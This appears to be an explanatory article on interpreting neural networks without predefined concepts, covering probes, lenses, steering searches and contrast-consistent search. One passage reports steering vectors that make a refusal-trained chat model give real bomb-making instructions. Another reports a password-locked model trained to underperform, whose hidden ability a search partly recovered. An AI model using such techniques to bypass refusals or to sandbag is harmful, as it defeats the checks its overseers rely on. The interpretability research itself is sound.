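# Interpreting Neural Networks Without a Prior List of Features

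## What it means to interpret a network without a list of features

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts automatically. Developers choose the training data and the goal, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and mostly do not know them. Interpretability is the field in which researchers try to recover those rules, or at least work out what the numbers inside a running network stand for.

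Most work on interpreting neural networks starts with a guess about what a network represents. For example, a researcher who suspects that a language model represents whether a sentence is positive or negative collects examples of both and looks for a difference inside the model. This works badly when nobody has a good guess, either because the network is unfamiliar or because it has learned regularities that people have missed. The alternative is to look for structure inside the network first and then name it, using the network's own outputs and internal states as evidence. A name chosen this way is a bootstrapped label.

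### Activations, probes and interventions

The network under study, called the target model, processes its input in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one position in the input, such as one word of a text. Each number in the list belongs to one neuron. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the basic tools.

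Suppose a network reads restaurant reviews and drafts the owner's reply, and one of its layers produces two numbers per review. A researcher wants to know whether this layer carries the star rating. She trains a probe, a small separate model that receives only the activation and has to predict the rating; the target model itself stays as it was. Say the probe settles on the rule "first number plus half the second". On four fresh reviews it does this:

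| Stars | Activation | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.5 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 4 | (3, 2) | 4 |
| 5 | (3, 3) | 4.5 |

The usual score is explained variance. Always guessing the average rating, 3, gives errors of 2, 1, 1 and 2, whose squares add up to 10. The squares of the probe's errors add up to 0.5, so its explained variance is 1 − 0.5/10, or 0.95. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The same formula can score a method that rebuilds whole activations, with the original activation in place of the star rating.

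The probe's rule also defines a direction in the space of possible activations. Its prediction rises fastest when the activation moves two steps in the first number for every step in the second. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents, and researchers often assume that the network represents each feature as a direction of this kind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under this assumption, the network combines concepts by adding their directions, and a concept is more intense the further the activation extends along its direction. Successful linear probes support the view that some concepts work like this, but in at least some models, not all of them do.

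A score of 0.95 shows that the activation contains enough information to predict the rating, but not that the network uses that information. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the internal state and watches the output. She might add (2, 1) to the activation of the two-star review, which turns (2, 0) into (4, 1) and raises the probe's prediction from 2 to 4.5, and then run the later layers on the altered activation. If the draft reply changes from an apology to thanks, the direction affects the output. If the reply stays the same, the probe has probably detected something that merely accompanies the rating.

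Examining neurons one by one is a poor way to find features. A layer can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has neurons, but it can have many more that overlap slightly. This overlap causes little interference when few features are present at the same time, so a network with more features to represent than neurons can store them along overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition.

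*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, but how much large trained models depend on it remains in dispute. Even so, it affects how far one can trust a probe. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which one feature adds 1 to a single number and another subtracts 1 from it. A rule that reads a positive value as one feature and a negative value as the other fails only when both are present, so it recovers almost everything when the features are rare. The best linear probe never explains more than half the variance, however rare the features are, so a low probe score is weak evidence that a feature is absent.

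### Starting from a list: chess concepts in AlphaZero

The most thorough early use of the guess-first method was *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network, combined with a search procedure, plays at superhuman strength. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether the network nevertheless represents the concepts that human players use.

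The researchers defined a concept as a function, written in advance, that takes a board position and returns a number. For example, one function returns 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation has separate sub-scores for features such as mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, for things like forks and pins. They took positions from 100,000 human games, recorded the 16,384 numbers that each of the network's 20 layers produces for each position, and trained a linear probe for every concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. They added a penalty that made each probe use only a few of those numbers, to limit how much of the concept the probe could compute itself.

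Two controls tested whether probes could succeed even if the network had not learned the concept. Probes on the raw board measured how much of a concept was available before the network processed it, and probes for random numbers tested whether the method could fit an arbitrary target.

The probes recovered many concepts. For Stockfish's total score, explained variance exceeded 0.75 after ten layers, once training had reached 64,000 steps. A few concepts, several of them about pawns, stayed near zero throughout training. The most extreme errors on the total score included twelve positions that the probe rated better for White than Stockfish did. In all twelve, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish relies on its search to resolve unfinished exchanges, so its score for a position may not reflect them. What the network computes overlapped heavily with the human-written concept but was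 not identical to it.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, so a probe may have found something that merely accompanies the concept. They also acknowledge that intervening on the board is difficult because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if the queen is shielding her king, moving her away to make her uncapturable exposes the king to check. The more basic limit is that the method can only probe for concepts someone has already written down. The study could find mobility and king safety because chess engineers had already coded them, but none of its scores can show whether the network has ideas that human players lack.

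So they also tried the other order. Non-negative matrix factorisation is a technique that approximates a large table of numbers as sums of a few recurring patterns, and nobody has to supply it with any chess concepts. It gave 36 patterns per layer, 720 in all. Some were easy to read: one in the third layer counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained. (Later researchers did get ideas out of AlphaZero that were new to grandmasters.)

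A list can also fail because it is slightly wrong. OthelloGPT is a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of moves alone, without being shown a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) probed it for the state of each square, black, white or empty, and found that linear probes did poorly while more flexible ones did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so they asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy of the linear probes went from about 75% to over 99%. (Always guessing the likeliest colour gets 62%.)

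They then added the new directions to the network's activations to flip a disc, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it, which is strong evidence that the predictions depend on these directions. But "mine" and "yours" were still a human guess, though a better one than before. There are few ways to describe an Othello disc, so a person can try them all, but nobody could try every possible feature for a network trained on protein sequences or most of the web.

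### Finding structure and naming it

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Concept-based interpretability starts from a role, such as "represents king safety", and searches for the part of the network that fills it. Reverse engineering takes the network apart, describes what each part does, and then tests the description. Methods for bootstrapped labels follow the same order as reverse engineering, and each has two steps that are easy to confuse. Finding produces a piece of structure, such as a direction, a group of inputs, or a text generated from an activation. Naming assigns that structure a meaning in words. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, has a separate stage for each step.

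Either step, finding structure or naming it, can fail while the other succeeds. The late-layer patterns in AlphaZero have been found but not named. Conversely, Sharkey and colleagues note that people can usually come up with a plausible description of the inputs that push an activation furthest along an arbitrarily chosen direction. A good name therefore doesn't prove that the direction is a real unit of the network's computation. When a method produces text straight from an activation, both steps happen at once, which makes it harder to tell which one failed.

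Both steps depend on prior assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved this for the finding step in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). For example, suppose pictures differ in two independent ways, size and brightness, which follow the same bell curve. The sum and difference of the two, suitably scaled, are also independent, also follow bell curves, and account for the same pictures with the same frequencies. The unlabelled pictures therefore give no reason to prefer size and brightness over the mixtures. The theorem shows that any set of independent factors whose distribution has a density has infinitely many thoroughly mixed alternatives that fit equally well. Choosing among them requires assumptions about the method and the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that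 random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

The same difficulty turns up in trained networks, although that result is about learning from data and a trained network may have structure that makes the problem easier. A sparse autoencoder, the most widely used tool for finding features, is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each sparse autoencoder design assumes concepts are laid out in a certain way. Two common designs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest, and another assumes that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. Each design tends to miss concepts that don't fit its assumption. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) adds that many existing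 methods do not reliably find a single canonical set of features.

The choice of training text also partly determines what researchers can find. According to Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on general text usually have no good direction for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat transcripts do.

The prior list can come back in the naming step. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a method for image networks that groups the pictures to which a neuron responds most strongly, without using labels, and then picks each group's name from a predefined set of concepts. A person or language model who writes the name freely has many more names to choose from, but is still limited to things people have words for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss the "sentiment neuron", which OpenAI researchers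 found in 2017 to track whether text was positive or negative. The familiar word encourages readers to assume that the machine's concept is the human one. Hewitt and colleagues would mark it as a new word, a machine's "sentiment", until someone has worked out where the two concepts differ. They grant that ordinary language may be able to describe anything at sufficient length, but argue that a paragraph is clumsy to reason with. They also grant that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it, so a new word helps avoid a false label but doesn't tell researchers what the correct one is.

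Working with "no prior vocabulary" is thus a matter of degree. A researcher who trains a probe for king safety has chosen that concept in advance. Matrix factorisation assumes a set number of patterns that add together, and a sparse autoencoder assumes directions of which only a few are active at once. The last two methods constrain the form of the features but not their content, which is useful when nobody knows what the features are.

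### What a bootstrapped label can draw on

One source of evidence for interpreting a network without a list of features is the output that a state leads to. If adding a direction to a language model's activations makes the model answer in French, "French" is a candidate name for that direction. A name obtained this way is an output-derived label. Another source is the statistics of the activations themselves, such as which patterns recur, which occur together, and which never do. Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders use these statistics. They can find structure that nobody would have thought to look for, but they don't provide names for it.

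The remaining material is the set of inputs that produce similar activations. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, looked for dense clusters of activations in ResNet152, a network that sorts photographs into categories. At layer 34 the activations formed a single cluster. By layer 97 it had split into two, animals and objects, and around layer 140 clusters for the final categories appeared. The clustering method was not given those categories, but the network had learned from photographs labelled with them, so a human list had already shaped the clusters. In a second network, trained on the same photographs without labels, the clusters did not match the categories, although in the middle layers nearby activations still tended to come from photographs in the same category.

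Labels based on a network's inputs can differ from labels based on its outputs without either being wrong. Suppose a state arises in a chatbot whenever a user is rude, and it makes the next sentence an apology. An analyst would call the state "rudeness" based on the inputs and "apology" based on the outputs. Each label implies something the other doesn't, and each needs evidence beyond the examples that suggested it, because checking "apology" against the same apologies would be circular.

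## Naming a state by its effect on the output

A language model writes text one token at a time. Each token is a word or a piece of one. In its last step, the model turns the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a token with a higher score is more likely to come next. This step uses a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. To get a token's score, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in the activation and adds up the results. Most models rescale the activation before computing the scores.

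The simplest way to label a direction by its effect on the output is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes an activation from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding matrix directly. Suppose the restaurant-review network's unembedding matrix has the rows (1, 1) for "thanks", (−1, 0) for "sorry" and (1, −2) for "table". The direction that predicted star ratings, (2, 1), then gives "thanks" a score of 3, "table" 0 and "sorry" −2. An analyst who had never thought of star ratings could still see that this direction pushes the reply towards thanks and away from an apology.

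Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The shortcut works because what one layer adds can survive to the end of the network. *U-Space* (2026) points out that the logit lens treats the skipped layers as if they changed nothing. This approximation is fair near the end of the network but poor near the beginning.

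### Two ways to name a feature from tokens

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to name features automatically. Its two methods both start from a direction that another technique, such as a sparse autoencoder, has already found.

VocabProj applies the logit lens to the direction itself:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v_f)

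Here v_f is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling step, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and w is a list with one score per token. These scores can be computed without running the target model. A labeller, the language model GPT-4o mini, then uses the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to write a one-sentence description of the feature.

TokenChange runs the target model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and records every vocabulary token's score at every position. It then runs the same passages with the feature held at a high value and averages the change in each token's score over all positions and passages. The labeller receives the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. The altered activation passes through all the later layers, so this intervention can pick up indirect effects that VocabProj misses.

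The researchers compared both methods with the usual one, in which the labeller sees the passages that activate a feature most. They sampled sparse-autoencoder features from three small language models (4,160 from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small), plus 2,560 neurons from a chat version of Llama. They ran two tests on every description.

In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature is more active, on average, on the first five. In the output test, the researchers force the feature to unusual values while the target model continues openings such as "I think", then repeat this with two randomly chosen features. A judge model reads the description and the three sets of texts and picks the set that best matches the description. Random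 guessing would be correct a third of the time.

Labels from activating inputs generally scored higher than those from VocabProj and TokenChange on the input test and lower on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 points. For the Llama neurons, they passed the input test 86% of the time, against 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. For Gemma's residual-stream features, they passed the output test 49% of the time, against 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. On GPT-2's residual-stream features, however, all three methods scored 43% or 44% on the output test. Combining all three sources of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

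Part of this pattern comes from the design, because TokenChange amplifies a feature to name it and the output test amplifies the same feature to check the name. The absolute scores are also modest. If the judge guessed whenever a description didn't help, a score of 57% would mean that the description helped for only about a third of the features.

One feature from the study shows how a label based only on inputs or only on outputs leads to wrong predictions. The feature is most active on sentences about business and finance, especially competition, so an analyst who looked only at inputs might call it "business rivalry" and expect amplifying it to produce talk of markets. Amplifying it instead makes the model write about war. An analyst who looked only at that effect might call it "war" and wrongly expect it to respond to a report from a battlefield. The combined evidence suggests that the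 feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

The combined label is better, but neither test checks it as a whole, because the output test uses neutral openings with no business context. A more direct check would be to switch the feature off in a sentence such as "the two airlines began a price" and see whether "war" becomes less likely.

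Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand with output-based descriptions from VocabProj. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described different but complementary aspects, for another 23% the output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one, and for 13% they had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

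Output-derived labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. In some of Gemma's sparse autoencoders, up to 29% of the features never activated on the reference data. For each of 1,850 of these "dead" features, the researchers built about 1,600 prompts from its output-based descriptions and tokens. Among the residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one of their prompts, compared with only 9% of the features from the MLPs, a component inside each layer. With so many prompts per feature, some could have worked by chance, so a comparison with prompts built from random tokens would show how much the labels contributed.

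### Accounting for the skipped layers

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the logit lens's assumption with a measurement. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a table (the Jacobian) of how much each number in the final activation changes when one nudges each number in an earlier activation. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, computed this table at many positions in 1,000 texts, including effects on later positions, and averaged the results into one matrix J per layer. The lens then scores the tokens for an activation h:

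lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The norm is again the rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order. If J leaves every activation unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

Counting later positions matters because a model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves facts, such as "basketball", that may only become useful several words later. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda notes that versions of the lens restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from counting later positions.

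In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, Claude answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the five most likely answers 88% of the time. The lens also picked up words that Claude was not about to write. When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared near the top of the lens at one depth and "seven" deeper in the network.

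The averaged Jacobian can be used to name a direction as well as an activation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) inserts it into VocabProj, scoring each token against a direction and reporting the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

Averaging has a cost. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength with which the lens responds to a direction v is a product of three quantities:

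‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first is the average size of the direction's effect. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across positions in a text and across different texts. If a direction pushes strongly towards "yes" in half the texts and equally strongly towards "no" in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the lens does not detect it.

### Searching for directions with large effects

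All of these methods need somebody to supply the direction or activation. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, use the size of an effect to find directions. They choose a prompt, an early layer and a later layer, and add a random vector of fixed length to the activations at the early layer. An optimiser then adjusts the vector, keeping its length the same, to change the activations at the later layer as much as possible. Repeating this from other starting points gives more vectors, and the researchers can force each new one to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. They name each vector only after reading what the model writes when that vector is added.

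The objective doesn't mention any behaviour. The reasoning is that networks damp most random disturbances, so if a vector has an unusually large effect for its length, the later layers probably use its direction. In Mack's experience, random vectors of the same length mostly made the model rephrase its usual answer.

From the single prompt "How can I make a bomb?", the search produced 32 vectors for Qwen-14B-Chat, a model trained to refuse such requests. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. With two others, the model answered as if the question were about a fantasy game, and with another two it gave real instructions. A vector found from one arithmetic problem made a smaller model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%.

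A follow-up by Mack and Turner, *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), learns many directions at once. It approximates the change at the later layer, for a vector θ added at the early one, as a sum of simple units:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ α_i (exp(⟨v_i, θ⟩) − 1) u_i

Unit i responds to how far θ points along v_i and adds a change of strength α_i in the direction u_i. The method found 512 directions for a model with 7 billion weights in about 30 seconds on one processor. One test used a mathematics model that its developers had trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the best direction raised its accuracy from 3% to 23%.

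A simpler version replaces the exponential with a straight line, so the search looks for the directions that the Jacobian between the two layers stretches most. Mack and Turner got their worst results this way, but later work was more encouraging. In *Power Steering* (2026), Omar Ayyub computes these directions in about 15 passes through the model per pair of layers, few enough to try every pair. The best direction in a small Qwen model raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 6% to 90%. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), Ayyub and Strand compared this version with the original search on seven sets of test questions. The simpler version did almost as well when they scored the model's first token, and slightly worse when they judged its full answers.

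Ayyub suggests that the arithmetic direction, which would be easy to label "step-by-step reasoning", may just help the model read problems written in the form "a=5+6, b=2+7". The model could already multiply two numbers correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly, and the direction lowered its accuracy on hard word problems from 79% to 68%, though that drop may also come from a steering strength chosen for the easier task.

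A large effect is not always interesting. Some of Ayyub's directions greatly changed the output probabilities but barely changed the text. The method worked best on prompts that leave the model balanced between two responses, such as complying and refusing. On stories and code, it mostly changed style and formatting.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* describes a search that works on outputs instead of later activations. It trains small additions to a model so that the model's answers differ from usual but remain confident. Five of 20 runs gave a direction that reproduced the new behaviour well. A language model labelled one of the five "adds a third character to the conversation", but subtracting that direction reliably produced alliterative, poetic text. The author suspects that the direction mixes two separate behaviours, in which case the label described only one.

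A more basic objection, raised in the discussion of Mack and Turner's first post, is that the search may add states that never occur when the model runs normally, and so show what a network can be made to do rather than what it does. One reply pointed out that the search had recovered hidden behaviours that Mack had trained into a model, which suggests that at least some of its findings are real. Ayyub tested this for the arithmetic direction. Without steering, the model's activations on arithmetic prompts extended 3.7 times as far along that direction as along random ones, compared with 0.6 times on word problems without mathematics. The model therefore seems to use this direction in normal operation, but each new direction would need the same check.

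### What tokens cannot name

A list of tokens is also a prior vocabulary, made up of common text fragments that nobody chose to match the network's concepts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to represent the concept of a black hole to answer "event horizon". The Jacobian lens shows "black", which would fit black coffee equally well.

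One solution takes high-ranking tokens as possible first words, has the model complete each one into a phrase, and compares the activation each phrase produces with the original. Across 2,400 prompts and five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten 37% of the time with the Jacobian lens and 55% with a newer lens, compared with 22% for a method that uses a fixed list of concepts. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, it ranked in the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases. The main difficulty is therefore generating the right phrase, a problem output-derived labels were supposed to avoid.

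Vocabularies also differ between models. Qwen's includes many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. Nanda and two colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen and found tokens meaning "what does it mean" after ambiguous lines, such as a line of verse that at first looks like prose. Suppressing the directions for those tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out the context, although the results are preliminary. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar states but no single token that would reveal them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that some features, such as those that track a token's position in the text, are hard to express in words.

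Early layers are even harder to interpret. Even with the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues found the readings from roughly the first third of the network noisy and mostly uninterpretable. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) used a different Jacobian method on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and left the early layers out of its results because the decoded tokens were unintelligible. These layers may still contain something of interest, but the effect of their states on the output may depend too much on what later layers do with them.

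An accurate description of a state's effect may leave out what the state is about. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that improve a model's reasoning when added to its activations. The last-layer vector mainly makes the answer more likely to start with tokens such as "To" and "Step". That description is correct, but a reader would not guess from it that the vector came from training on reasoning.

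Very different states can also have the same effect. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024), Goldman-Wetzler and Turner report more than 800 mutually perpendicular directions in one model that each make it write code. The label "write code" fits all of them, so it doesn't distinguish one from another.

Conversely, a model can use information that never appears as a word in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. Claude supplied one, yet "adjective" did not appear among the lens's top tokens. It did appear when they asked Claude which part of speech would come next.

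The part of a concept's activation built from lens directions made up only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new word among the top five answers 59% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so only 5% of the time. The lens thus seems to isolate the information about a concept that the model can readily output as words. A label based on output words is a poor way to find out what the rest of the activation does.

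### When the outputs are not words

The same arithmetic applies to outputs other than words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens to image classifiers, whose output layer has one row per category. The result is still readable because people named the categories before training.

In a chess network, each row would stand for a move, and a state's label would list the moves it makes more or less likely. A strong player might recognise a theme in the list. But whether a move is good depends on the position, so a state that stands for one idea, such as "attack the pinned piece", would favour different moves on different boards. Under Ostrow and colleagues' formula, averaging over positions would then hide the idea. Averaging only over similar positions might help, but someone would have to decide what counts as similar.

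Naming a state by its effect on the output is less useful for protein models, because their vocabulary consists mainly of the 20 standard amino acids. A biologist could learn almost nothing from a label such as "makes leucine more likely", even if it is accurate.

Researchers can still use effects to find structure, even if they no longer use them to name it. They can search for directions with large effects and measure how much of the network's behaviour depends on them. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) does something similar for ESM2, a protein model. It extracts a simplified version of the model's computation that recovers 82% to 89% of the original performance. This is good evidence that the method found parts that matter, but the score does not depend on what those parts are called.

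When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a protein as a bare string of letters, the Jacobian lens returned words for the protein's biological function. Claude had learned from text in which people discuss proteins, so its vocabulary contained suitable words. A network trained only on sequences has no such words in its output layer, so the names for its states have to come from somewhere else.

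## Probes trained on the network's own answers

A network's own outputs can serve as labels for training a probe, even when those outputs are not words. A chess network picks a move, a protein model fills in a missing amino acid, and the restaurant-review network either apologises or doesn't. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records what it does each time, and trains a probe to predict the result from activations at an earlier layer or an earlier point in the text. Nobody has to list concepts or label the inputs by hand.

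Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 reviews "apology" or "no apology" according to whether the network's own draft reply apologizes, and a probe trained on the network's state halfway through its layers correctly predicts the label for 95% of new reviews. The apology is then predictable from that state before the network writes it. But, as with any probe, the score doesn't show what the state represents. Bad reviews tend to get apologies, so a probe might score just as well if the state carried only the star rating.

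*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. A researcher who has translated an activation into a readable description should also be able to translate the description back into an activation, run the remaining layers on it, and nearly always get the same output. Here, she would replace the activation with one built only from "apology" or "no apology" and check whether the network still apologises in the same cases.

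### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may come from what the probe learned from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these random tags, so the probe had to memorise them word by word. The useful number is the gap between the two scores:

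selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe got 97.3% and 92.8% right, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the small network could memorise almost any assignment of tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

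*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that the control task is nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal model for the task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't help a probe learn random tags, since activations that make words easier to identify also make their tags easier to memorise. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of this in ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly higher accuracy but lower selectivity than its second, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations,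 which is higher when the probe has to memorise the labels.

Probes can also be trained on labels taken from a network's behaviour, with controls that test a particular rival explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied states from a model's written-out reasoning into another run and labelled each state by whether the model then recovered the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model,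 and all 50 scored higher than their controls. This shows that they were detecting more than position, but not what else they detected.

The researcher with the restaurant reviews could do the same by shuffling the apology labels among reviews with equal star ratings. But each such control rules out only the rival explanation it was designed to test, and the researcher has to think of that explanation first.

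### Replacing labels with a logical constraint

Labels taken from a network's answers include its mistakes, so if a language model repeats a common misconception, a probe trained on its answers learns to predict the misconception. The activations may contain more accurate information than the answers. *Intention Collapse* (2026) describes probes that use activations from just before a model answers to predict whether the answer will be correct. In some cases these probes performed above chance even though a multiple-choice format had lowered the model's accuracy. However, training such a probe requires known correct answers, which aren't available for the hardest questions.

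*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for training a probe that replaces labels with the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The researchers write out each yes-or-no question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", run the language model on both texts and record an activation from each. The most obvious difference between the two activations is the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe to turn an activation into a probability p that the text is true. For a pair x+ (the "Yes" text) and x− (the "No" text), training minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

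[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term on the right penalises uncertain outputs. If p(x+) = 0.9 and p(x−) = 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. Two outputs of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.25, while 1 and 0 would give zero. To answer the question, the researchers average 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

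A probe that gives 0 to every true statement and 1 to every false one also has zero loss, so training does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one. That choice uses the correct answers, although they describe a way to make it without them in principle.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the true answers gave 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt for a model called UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers may have misled the model's output while its activations stayed accurate, but the researchers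 note that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the prompt may simply have been unfamiliar to the model.

### Other properties that satisfy the constraint

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these logical requirements. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be used to satisfy them. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its two outputs for each pair are fully confident and add up to 1, so the loss is zero, yet they depend only on whether the question mentions an animal. The loss can be minimized by any feature that flips between the two texts of a pair, and a vast number of features besides truth do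 this.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe can only use what the network represents along a direction, and training tends to produce a probe for whatever is most prominent among those things. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what happens when something other than truth is prominent.

One experiment paired each film review with two texts, one calling it positive and the other negative, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. For the language model Chinchilla, the CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes instead separated banana from shed perfectly; they differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two standard methods that do not use logic, principal component analysis (which finds the direction of greatest variation) and a clustering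 method, also separated the two words. A probe trained on the true labels still worked well, so the information about the reviews was still present.

Examples in real datasets don't end in "Banana", so the researchers also tried a more natural distraction. They inserted a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", choosing her opinion at random for each review. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may have found the model's representation of what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that they may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in Alice's line.

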